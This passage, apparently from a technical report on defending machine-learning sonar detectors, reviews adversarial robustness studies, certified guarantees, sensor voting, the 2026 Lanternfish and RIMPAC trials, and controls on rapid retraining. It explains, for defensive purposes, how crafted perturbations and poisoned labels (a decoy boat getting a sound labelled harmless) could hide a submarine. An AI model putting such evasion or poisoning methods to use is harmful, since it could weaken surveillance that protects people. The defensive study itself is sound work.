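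The order reverses on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of industrial products and materials, some with defects. At 2/255, RODEO's AUROC falls from 61.5% to 14.9%, and COBRA's from 89.1% to 75.1%. Undersea detection probably resembles this test more than CIFAR-10, where a detector only has to tell cars from cats. A faint submarine slightly changes normal sea noise, much as a scratch on a bottle slightly changes an otherwise normal picture.

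Some of COBRA's AUROCs under attack must be too high. On pictures of carpet, the AUROC rises under attack from 60.7% to 84.9%, and on handwritten digits it rises from 92.8% to 96.4%. An attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so a working attack would never raise the AUROC. The true attacked figure for carpet is therefore at most 60.7%, which lowers the MVTec-AD average to at most 73.5%. The attack evidently pushed some scores the wrong way, so the other attacked figures may also be too high. COBRA is still much harder to fool than Deep SVDD or PatchCore, but how much harder is uncertain.

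### Cleaning up the input

Adversarial training needs many normal examples and a model that developers can retrain. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) protect a detector that works without either. The detector uses a large pretrained image network with fixed weights, stores patch embeddings from as few as one to eight normal images, and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest stored patches.

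The first part of the defence scores several copies of the image, each shifted by up to seven pixels, and takes the median score at each position. The network cuts every image into a fixed grid of patches, so a perturbation designed for one alignment of the grid works less well on another. The second part is a small network that learns to convert perturbed embeddings back into clean ones, using attacked and noisy copies of the few stored images.

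With four normal images per category, the undefended detector's AUROC on MVTec-AD fell from 97.5% to 25.8% under PGD at 8/255. The defence raised the AUROC under attack to 76.2% without reducing it on clean images. An adaptive attack, which averaged its gradient over random shifts and passed it through the clean-up network, lowered the defended AUROC to 67.1%.

Khan and Krawczyk take this as proof that the defence does more than mask gradients, but the test was too weak to establish that. A nearest-neighbour distance gives an unsteady gradient because the nearest neighbour keeps changing, so the attack took its gradients from another small network, trained on clean images to predict the distance. The attack ran for only 20 steps. On VisA, a second set of product photographs, it did slightly less damage than plain PGD (an AUROC of 62.5% against 61.8%), although an attacker who knows more should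 never do worse. So 67.1% is best read as an upper limit on the defended detector's AUROC under attack.

In the same experiment, the clean-up network alone reached 78.4% on MVTec-AD under PGD, the shifts alone 53.7%, and both together 76.2%. The shifts mainly helped locate the defect within the image. If a sonar operator only needs an alarm for a whole clip, the clean-up network may be enough.

Shifting a sound clip slightly in time is harmless, but shifting a spectrogram in frequency moves the lines produced by a vessel's machinery, so the detector might mistake one vessel for another.

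### Defences tested on sonar

The most direct sonar work uses side-scan images rather than passive listening. *ROSAR* searches for counterexamples, which are perturbed images that make a network miss or mislabel an object it had found. For each object, it uses binary search to look for the smallest perturbation with which PGD succeeds, allowing up to two minutes per attempt. The researchers collected 1,017 counterexamples, trained the network on them for 15 passes and repeated the search.

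After retraining, the median perturbation needed to fool the network rose from 0.73% of each pixel's brightness to 1.37%. On clean images, however, the share of objects it found fell from 82% to 54%, while false detections fell from 76 to 15. On images from a storm, the share found fell from 74% to 53%. The retrained network therefore behaves partly like the old one with a stricter threshold. Average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds, rose slightly on clean images, from 0.64 to 0.68, so a lower threshold might let the network detect some of the objects it no longer finds.

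The gain in tolerance may also be smaller than it looks. The search covers only objects that the network detects in the unaltered image, so a network can appear more tolerant simply because it detects fewer, more obvious objects. *ROSAR* also used PGD to make the training examples and to test the result, and it notes that a failed search is not a formal guarantee of robustness.

A second version of the detector was trained on images with darkened lines, which imitate the data lost in rough seas. The original version stopped detecting the typical object when the lines were 4.6% darker than normal, and the retrained version when they were 6.4% darker. In the real storm images, such lines were completely black.

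For ship noise, Xie, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Advancing Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition via Adaptive Data Pruning and Smoothness-Inducing Regularization*, add a penalty when a classifier gives different answers for a clip and a noisy copy of it:

loss = ordinary loss + α [ KL(p, p̃) + KL(p̃, p) ]

Here p and p̃ are the class probabilities for the clean and noisy clips, KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other, and α weights the penalty. With Mel spectrograms, this method raised accuracy from 77.1% to 82.8% on ShipsEar and from 74.9% to 77.1% on DeepShip. Also removing near-identical training clips raised ShipsEar accuracy to 88.8%.

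Xie and colleagues describe the resulting classifier as more resilient to perturbations, but they trained it with random noise and measured only its accuracy on ordinary recordings. Random noise in training does little against crafted changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with images. Developers could turn the penalty into a defence by replacing the randomly altered copy with one that PGD has made as different as possible.

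They could also add momentum to that attack. Each PGD step then follows a running average of past gradients,

g ← μ g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

where μ sets how much of the past to keep and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The average makes the attack less likely to get stuck, and in image research its perturbations often transfer better to other models. For ship noise, momentum-based adversarial training would use this attack for the maximum in the training formula. Momentum only changes how the software finds the training perturbations, so the trained detector needs the same tests as any other.

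*Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "adversarial" for a training method that involves no opponent or crafted signals. One part of the network learns to predict the distance to the ship, the depth of the water or the wind speed, while the shared layers learn features from which that part can't predict them. The aim is to recognise a ship equally well in calm and windy weather. The method reached 80.95% accuracy on 12 classes from ShipsEar.

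| Method | Added in training | Tested against |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on counterexamples (side-scan images) | PGD perturbations and darkened lines | PGD, and natural variation from storms |
| Smoothness penalty (ship noise) | Random noise | Natural variation only |
| "Adversarial" multi-task learning (ship noise) | Labels for distance, depth or wind | Natural variation only |

### Proving that a decision cannot change

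Tests can only show that particular attacks failed. A certified radius is a perturbation size below which a model's decision provably stays the same, whatever the attack. If a score changes by at most K times the length of the perturbation, a contact with score s and a threshold τ have the certified radius

R = (s − τ) / K

For the one-step flow matching detector of Li and colleagues, K is L + 1, where L is the most that the detector's network f can change per unit of perturbation length. The network learns to return −x for every normal input x, so the score, ‖f(x) + x‖, is close to zero for normal inputs. A perturbation changes f(x) by at most L times its length and x by exactly its length, so it changes their sum by at most L + 1 times its length.

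The function f must change about as fast as its input to copy a normal input with its sign reversed, so L is at least about 1 and K at least about 2. A contact that scores 1 above the threshold then has a certified radius of at most 0.5. Ordinary training doesn't keep L that low. If each of three layers can stretch a change tenfold, L may be as high as 1,000, which would shrink the radius to about 0.001. Li and colleagues suggest limiting L during training by controlling how far each layer can stretch its input. Their main experiments, on 47 tabular datasets, measure accuracy and speed, not resistance to attacks.

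Other designs fix the constant in advance. OCSDF, a one-class model for images, uses a network with K = 1 to estimate how far an input lies from the edge of the normal data. In the tests Mirzaei and colleagues ran for COBRA, OCSDF's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.7% to 31.3% at 4/255. The network still satisfied the limit on K, but the limit was too loose to prevent the drop. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.87. With K = 1, each score can then change by up to 0.87, so the scores of a normal image and an anomaly can move up to 1.74 closer together.

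Randomized smoothing works with any detector, even one whose internals are too complicated to analyse. The system makes many copies of a clip, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and goes with the majority. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if a share p of noisy copies gives the majority answer, that answer can't change within

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

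where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p below it. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can reduce the share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than R.

Take a five-second clip with 80,000 samples of unit power, noise with σ = 0.1, and 99% agreement. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the certified radius is 0.23. The clip itself has a length of √80,000, or 283, so the guarantee covers perturbations up to

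20 log₁₀ (0.23 / 283) ≈ −62 dB

relative to the signal. That is very little. The threat model for the strait allows added sound 10 dB below the submarine's own noise. If the submarine is 10 dB weaker than the rest of the recording, this sound is about 20 dB below the recording and 42 dB stronger than anything the guarantee covers. To cover it at the same agreement, the smoothing noise would have to be 22 dB stronger than the recording, and no detector would hear a submarine through that.

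The detector may well withstand much larger perturbations than the certificate guarantees, because the proof has to hold for the worst possible detector with the same agreement. Filtering to a 100 Hz band first leaves about 1,000 independent samples in five seconds, so with the same noise per sample the guarantee improves by 19 dB, to about 43 dB below the signal in that band.

The agreement is also an estimate. If 99% of 10,000 noisy copies set off an alarm, the true share could be slightly lower, so a careful tester would certify about 0.22 instead of 0.23. At 10,000 copies per clip, a 49-minute passage requires nearly six million detector runs for each beam, which is practical for a test but probably too slow for live monitoring of many beams.

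### The cost in faint contacts

Training a detector to ignore small changes conflicts with its main job, because a faint vessel is a small change to the background. Suppose the linear score described earlier has a threshold of 3, and an opponent can shift any score by 0.5. If the opponent can raise the scores of normal sounds, the threshold has to rise to 3.5 to prevent extra false alarms. If the score is proportional to received power and sound spreads equally in all directions, detection range then falls by 7% for ordinary contacts and by 13% for contacts whose scores the opponent lowers.

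If the opponent can change only its own vessel's sound, the threshold can stay at 3. Detection range then stays the same for ordinary contacts and falls by 7% for attacked ones. RODEO and COBRA perturb both normal and abnormal images in training. A developer defending against submarines in the strait should perturb only the artificial contacts, and train separately against false alarms if decoys are also a concern.

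Adversarial training also worsened performance on clean data in the image benchmarks, lowering COBRA's average AUROC from 90.7% to 84.1%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, this drop would reduce the share of anomalies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 32% to 18%. Without adversarial training, though, attacks reduced the AUROC to below 6% on every dataset.

Smoothing noise can also shorten detection range, because it is equally strong at all frequencies while sea noise is not. Smoothing noise 20 dB below the level of the whole recording has little effect where shipping is loud. In a quiet band where the sea noise is also 20 dB below the total, adding the smoothing noise doubles the noise and cuts the detection range by 29%. A submarine's weak tones may be easiest to hear in such a band, so developers should shape the smoothing noise to match the sea noise. The guarantee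 then covers only smaller perturbations in the quiet bands.

A developer can check whether adversarial training has made a detector miss faint machinery lines by adding single tones to normal recordings and measuring, before and after training, how strong each tone must be to set off an alarm.

### Choosing a defence and retesting it

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on what share of intruders would use crafted sound. Suppose the original detector finds submarines at 3 km, or at 2.25 km when they use crafted sound, and a hardened version finds them at 2.7 km in both cases. The hardened version has a longer average range only if more than 40% of intruders use crafted sound. A navy that considers such attacks unlikely might reasonably keep the original.

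The following procedure gives the figures for that decision:

1. Measure the original detector on whole passages, with and without the attack, at one false alarm per hydrophone per day. Decide in advance how much range for ordinary contacts the navy is willing to give up.
2. Calculate whether a guarantee could cover the budget in the threat model. If it falls short by tens of decibels, use it at most as a supplement.
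3. Choose a defence that suits the detector. If developers can retrain the model, start with adversarial training on artificial contacts near the limit of detection. If its weights are fixed, try a clean-up network.
4. Train two control versions, one without the defence and one with random noise of the same power in place of crafted perturbations. If the noise version does as well under attack, the crafted training has added nothing.
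5. Set a new threshold for each version, using the same held-out normal recordings. Otherwise a stricter threshold can look like a better defence.
6. Craft new attacks against each version, including adaptive ones that take the defence into account. Also try perturbations made on the original detector, since these can succeed where masked gradients stop a direct attack. Count a contact as hidden if any attack hides it.
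7. Test on kinds of vessel and perturbation that training did not include. A detector trained on added tones may have learned to recognise those tones and little else.
8. Report the results separately for strong and faint contacts, and for each season. Reject the defence if it costs more range than the navy agreed to give up.
9. Repeat the attack tests after any change to the weights, the input processing or the threshold.

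The sixth step deserves the most time, preferably from people who didn't build the defence. Khan and Krawczyk's detector lost nine percentage points on MVTec-AD when the attack took the defence into account. That result comes from a single 20-step attack, which they designed themselves.

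## Cross-checking sensors, reviewing alarms and controlling retraining

Even a hardened detector will miss some vessels that use crafted sound, but other hydrophones, other kinds of sensor or an operator may still detect them. Fusion combines the outputs of several sensors or models into one decision, and it helps most when no single signal can fool them all.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three sensors watch the same water. Each misses 10% of vessels and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty periods, and their errors are independent. The system raises an alarm when at least two sensors do. It then misses a vessel only if two or three sensors miss it:

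3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. The same sum with 1% errors gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%.

If an opponent silences one sensor, both of the others have to detect the vessel, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Misses rise to 19%, nearly twice the rate of a single working sensor. Other voting rules have different weaknesses:

| Sensors needed for an alarm | Misses | False alarms | Misses with one sensor silenced | False alarms with one sensor always alarming |
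|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 19% | 2.0% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.01% |

A navy worried about both hiding and flooding could use two rules. It would send an aircraft if two sensors raised an alarm, but just have an operator look more closely if only one did.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, asked how many sensors an opponent must control before their reports become worthless. The answer is a share of

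1 / (a + b)

where a is the chance that a compromised sensor changes "no contact" to "contact", and b is the chance of the opposite change. If compromised sensors reverse every report, half of them are enough. An opponent in the water who can hide a vessel but can't invent one has a = 0, so it would have to silence every sensor. That is only the point at which the reports contain no information at all. Well before then, the system may miss too many vessels to be useful, as the 19% shows.

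### Models that fail together

These calculations assume that the sensors' errors are independent. If half of each sensor's misses have a common cause, such as a sound that all three models score as normal, the two-of-three vote misses about 5.8% of vessels instead of 2.8%. Adding more sensors with the same weakness cannot bring the figure below 5%. Three hydrophones that feed copies of one model are especially vulnerable, because a sound that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

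Models trained on the same recordings can share weaknesses even if their designs differ, since they may rely on the same fragile patterns. Using a different design sometimes helps. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) digitally added patches to pictures of uncrewed boats to hide them from a shore camera's detector. Patches made using one network hid 18–29% of boats from another network of the same family, but only 5–8% from a network of a different design trained on the same pictures. However, each percentage comes from fewer than 40 images, and the RAND image test and the radio study by Ma and colleagues found much stronger transfer of attacks between models.

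An analyst should measure how often two detectors miss the same attacked passage. If each misses 20% of attacked passages and their failures are independent, both would be expected to miss the same 4%. If both miss the same 18%, the second detector adds almost nothing. A plain energy detector is a good candidate for the second, because adding sound to a vessel's signal increases the energy it measures.

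### Checks between sensors

Operators can also use physics to check sensors' readings against each other. Sound takes about one second to travel 1,500 metres in seawater, so it can't reach two hydrophones that far apart with a difference of two seconds unless one of them picked up an echo. If echoes can't explain the delay, someone may have altered the data. A real sound that an opponent plays in the water will pass this test, but the same delays help to locate its source. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) estimates a hostile source's position and movement from differences in arrival time and frequency, allowing for reflections off the surface and seabed. A contact that sounds like a fishing boat but is 80 metres deep should trigger an alarm whatever its anomaly score.

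Smaller inconsistencies need a statistical test. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) addresses false sensor readings small enough to hide in the noise. It combines the gaps between predicted and measured values into

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where r lists the gaps and Σ describes how they normally vary together. For forty honest sensors, z should average 40 with a standard deviation of about 9. A second test checks whether the sign of a difference computed from z switches as often as chance predicts. An opponent who keeps z within its normal range may still push it the same way too often.

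*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) also describes counting how often each sensor disagrees with the group's decision and excluding those that disagree most. In the three-sensor example, an honest sensor disagrees with about one in twelve correct "contact" decisions, while a permanently silenced one disagrees with all of them, so a dozen ferry passages would expose it. Counting helps little against an opponent who silences a sensor only while their own submarine passes. If most of the sensors fail together, the method may exclude the one that is right.

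### Sound that doesn't match the movement

To detect disguised boats, Reifschneider compared the class that a shore camera assigns to a boat with the boat's movement on radar, assuming that an attacker can disguise the boat but not falsify the radar. The simplest cross-check raises an alarm when radar shows a boat and the camera doesn't. This covers the adversarial patches tested, because none of them made the camera's detector classify a hostile boat as harmless in 420 attempts. It doesn't cover a hostile boat that physically looks like a pleasure craft.

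For that case, Reifschneider tested simple limits, set for each type of boat, on speed and on closing speed (how fast the boat approaches the protected site). The test tracks began with real approaches from a week of US ship-tracking data and ended with simulated attacks. When boats posing as pleasure craft headed straight in at 15–20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, the closing-speed limit caught 94–95% of them and the speed limit about 12%. The closing-speed limit also caught more of these attacks than any of the statistical models compared. Together, the two limits wrongly flagged 4.9% of all harmless approaches and 12.3% of those by pleasure craft.

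An attacker can avoid the closing-speed limit by steering at an angle θ to the direct line, since

closing speed = speed × cos θ

At 20 knots and 60 degrees, a boat closes at about 10 knots, just below the limit of 10.9. The two limits together then flagged only 27% of attacks, and many of those flags were false alarms on the harmless part of the track. But a boat that stays below the closing-speed limit takes at least 31 minutes to arrive from 6 nautical miles. If the boat turned inward at the last nautical mile, the limits usually caught it, with a typical warning of half a minute.

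The idea suits undersea detection, but a submarine at 4 knots would stay below all the speed limits. An undersea version would have to use depth, course and behaviour, as the earlier checks for imitated whales do.

### Passive sonar, active sonar and magnetism

Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. An echo after four seconds means an object 3 km away, and adding crafted sound to a vessel's engine noise does not remove that echo. The pulse does reveal that someone is searching, and an opponent can transmit false echoes. Magnetic sensors look for the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion falls with the cube of distance, so at 1 km it is an eighth of what it is at 500 metres. Disagreements between the three can point to particular explanations:

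| Passive sonar | Active sonar | Magnetic sensor | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine-like sound | No echo | No change | Loudspeaker decoy |
| Nothing unusual | Moving echo | Change | Quiet or disguised steel vessel |
| Nothing unusual | Moving echo | No change | Whale, school of fish, or drone with little steel |
| "Fishing boat" | Echo from deep water | Change | Submarine imitating a fishing boat |

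A disagreement between two sensors is informative only if the object is within range of both. If a magnetic sensor registers nothing, that is weak evidence against a submarine 3 km away, so cross-checking works best in narrow channels.

### Two naval trials in 2026

The US Navy's Lanternfish exercise tested equipment for detecting underwater drones near a port. Ultra Maritime reports that its Sea Spear sonar consistently detected, tracked and classified medium and large drones there. According to Naval Technology, the 21-inch-wide sonar uncoils in the current until it is stiff and silent, then starts listening. Sea Spear worked with Seabed Sentry, an undersea sensing system from the defence company Anduril. Anduril says in a company release carried by Seapower, *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), that Seabed Sentry sent Sea Spear's tracks to Anduril's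 command software, Lattice, and on to a Navy operator's screen within seconds. Anduril calls this an "operator-free alert system" because nobody has to relay the alert by hand.

In this chain, Lattice receives tracks that the sonar has already produced. If the sonar classifies a drone as normal, it sends no track, and Lattice has nothing to cross-check unless another sensor detects the drone. Also passing on scores slightly below the threshold would give the later stages more data to check.

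The second trial took place at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise near Hawaii. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that two MH-60R helicopters used its SensorMAX system to analyse sound from sonobuoys, the floating hydrophones that aircraft drop. The crew could monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before. When a new sound turned up, operators labelled it, retrained the model and sent the update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Lockheed Martin says the retraining took under five minutes. A company engineer told the defence outlet Janes that SensorMAX had cut the time to initial detection by seven and a half minutes in an earlier test against a standard training target (Fabey, *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*).

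The companies' accounts of these trials give no detection or false-alarm rates, and none mentions adversarial testing. The companies or the Navy may have done such tests in private. The public claims show that the equipment worked in an exercise, but they are little evidence of how it would perform against an opponent who has studied the model.

### Fast retraining as a remedy and a way in

Fast retraining could be a strong defence. If a crew finds a vessel that is using crafted sound, it could retrain the model to recognise that sound while the vessel is still nearby. A submarine at 4 knots would travel only about 600 metres during five minutes of retraining, although capturing and labelling the sound would take extra time.

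The same process lets an opponent influence what the model learns. The opponent could have an ordinary fishing boat play an unusual sound near the sonobuoys until operators label it harmless, then have a submarine play the same sound. This form of data poisoning requires no access to the navy's computers.

How far poisoning can go depends on the opponent's share of the training data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studies a detector that keeps updating the average of its normal data and accepts anything within a fixed radius of it. The opponent repeatedly adds points at the edge to drag the average towards an attack. Genuine data pull it back, and the two balance when the average has moved, in units of the radius, by

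ν / (1 − ν)

where ν is the opponent's share. With 5% of the data, the opponent can move the average by only about 5% of the radius, however long it tries. With 80%, it can move it by four times the radius. A detector that learns from a year of recordings in a strait is probably near the low end. An update built from a dozen clips of one new sound may be near the high end, because the opponent could have supplied nearly all of them.

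### Poisoned and mistaken labels

Wrong labels can do serious damage without much effect on overall accuracy. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a network on about 9,600 recordings of road vehicles, of which 2.7% were trucks. After Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

The 95.7% figure should be interpreted with some caution. If the original network had recognised most trucks, losing them should have lowered overall accuracy by more than two points. Always answering "car" would have scored about 84%, so the network may have been poor at recognising trucks from the start. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 trucks in the largest attack, although the training data contained only about 182. The general argument doesn't depend on these results, because losing a rare class barely changes overall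 accuracy, as with the tugs in the test by Panteli and colleagues.

Accidental labelling errors also matter. Gerg and Cowen studied their effect on classifiers of detailed seabed sonar images in *Exploring the impact of erroneous labels on synthetic aperture sonar classifier performance*. Their training and validation data held 27,748 images, including 1,385 targets, and their test set held 21,188, including 639 targets. They deliberately mislabelled some of the training images and trained six types of network ten times at each error level. At the highest level, the number of wrong labels equalled half the number of targets, but only about 2.5% of all labels.

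Labelling background as targets lowered AUROC more than labelling targets as background did. The second error did more harm to the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both how many targets a network finds and how many of its alarms are real, and to results on a separate set of 60,819 artificial images that all contained targets. An analyst who checked only AUROC would therefore underrate the mistake that matters most in surveillance, labelling a submarine as background. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs coped better at every error level. The errors were random, and the labels used to choose the best version of each network stayed correct, so an opponent who picks which labels to corrupt could do more damage.

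### Controlling updates

The following controls make retraining harder to exploit:

1. Record the provenance of every clip: which sensor made it, when, who labelled it and on what evidence. Joint guidance from US and allied agencies, IC3's *AI Data Security*, recommends tracking provenance and using digital signatures. Dahme suggests computing a digital fingerprint of all recordings and labels together, so that changing one label changes the fingerprint and stops the training.
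2. Have a second person label important clips without seeing the first label, and limit how much of an update can come from one contact.
3. Before each update, run a fixed attack test on stored recordings, with clean and perturbed versions of the same passages. Keep these recordings out of training.
4. Compare results for each type of vessel, and reject the update if it misses contacts that the old model caught.
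5. Run the old and new models side by side at first, and let either raise an alarm.
6. Keep the previous signed version ready for rollback, and decide in advance what will trigger it. Lockheed Martin's *SensorMAX* page gives the size of its classifiers as under a megabyte, so an aircraft could easily carry several versions.

Signatures show that nobody has changed a label since it was signed, but not that the label was right. If a decoy fools the operator into signing a wrong label, the system will protect that label like any other. Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX page advertises the system as "Provenance-Tracked" with "full data pedigree", but doesn't explain how it would handle such a mistake.

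The fixed test can also miss weaknesses, because stored perturbations can lose their effect when the weights change, even if the new model is no harder to fool. There may be no time to craft fresh attacks during a flight, so the full test should follow as soon as possible. Until then, the old model should keep running alongside the new one.

### What operators catch

When operators review only alarms, the navy responds to a vessel only if the detector flags it and the operator accepts the alarm. If the detector catches 90% of vessels and the operator accepts 80% of its correct alarms, the navy responds to only 72% of vessels.

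The 80% figure is realistic. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports on 36 US service members who searched sonar images of the seabed for planted targets during about 24 hours without sleep. Automatic cues marked possible targets, some of them wrongly. Participants rejected 17–22% of the correct cues and accepted 21–27% of the false ones, so the group trusted the cues both too little and too much. When alert, they found 79.4% of targets with cues and 78.7% without.

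Their detection rate with cues held steady through the night, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The experiment can't show whether the cues protected them from fatigue, because nobody worked without cues while tired. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research on the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond less to a system that often raises false alarms. Doubling the number of sonobuoys per crew could worsen this effect, since it would double the false alarms if the rate per buoy stayed the same.

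People can respond more slowly to automation failures when more of their task is automated. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students did a simulated air-traffic task in which software handled 24 of 30 conflicts between aircraft and missed six. Students whose software only highlighted possible conflicts dealt with the missed ones faster than those whose software resolved conflicts by itself. Students caught fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a higher workload than usual, but caught more when they trusted the software more than usual. Telling operators to distrust the detector is therefore unlikely to be enough.

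A better safeguard is to give them some silence to review. Suppose an operator checks 20 randomly chosen ten-minute periods a day in which the detector raised no alarm. That is about 14% of a month's recordings from one beam. If a submarine's 49-minute passage fills about five such periods, the chance that the operator sees at least one of them is

1 − 0.86⁵ ≈ 53%

The operator still has to recognise the vessel. Supervisors can measure how often operators do so by mixing recordings of known vessels into the sample. Choosing only periods that scored just below the threshold would find ordinary faint contacts more efficiently, but a successful crafted sound may score far below it, so part of the sample has to be random.
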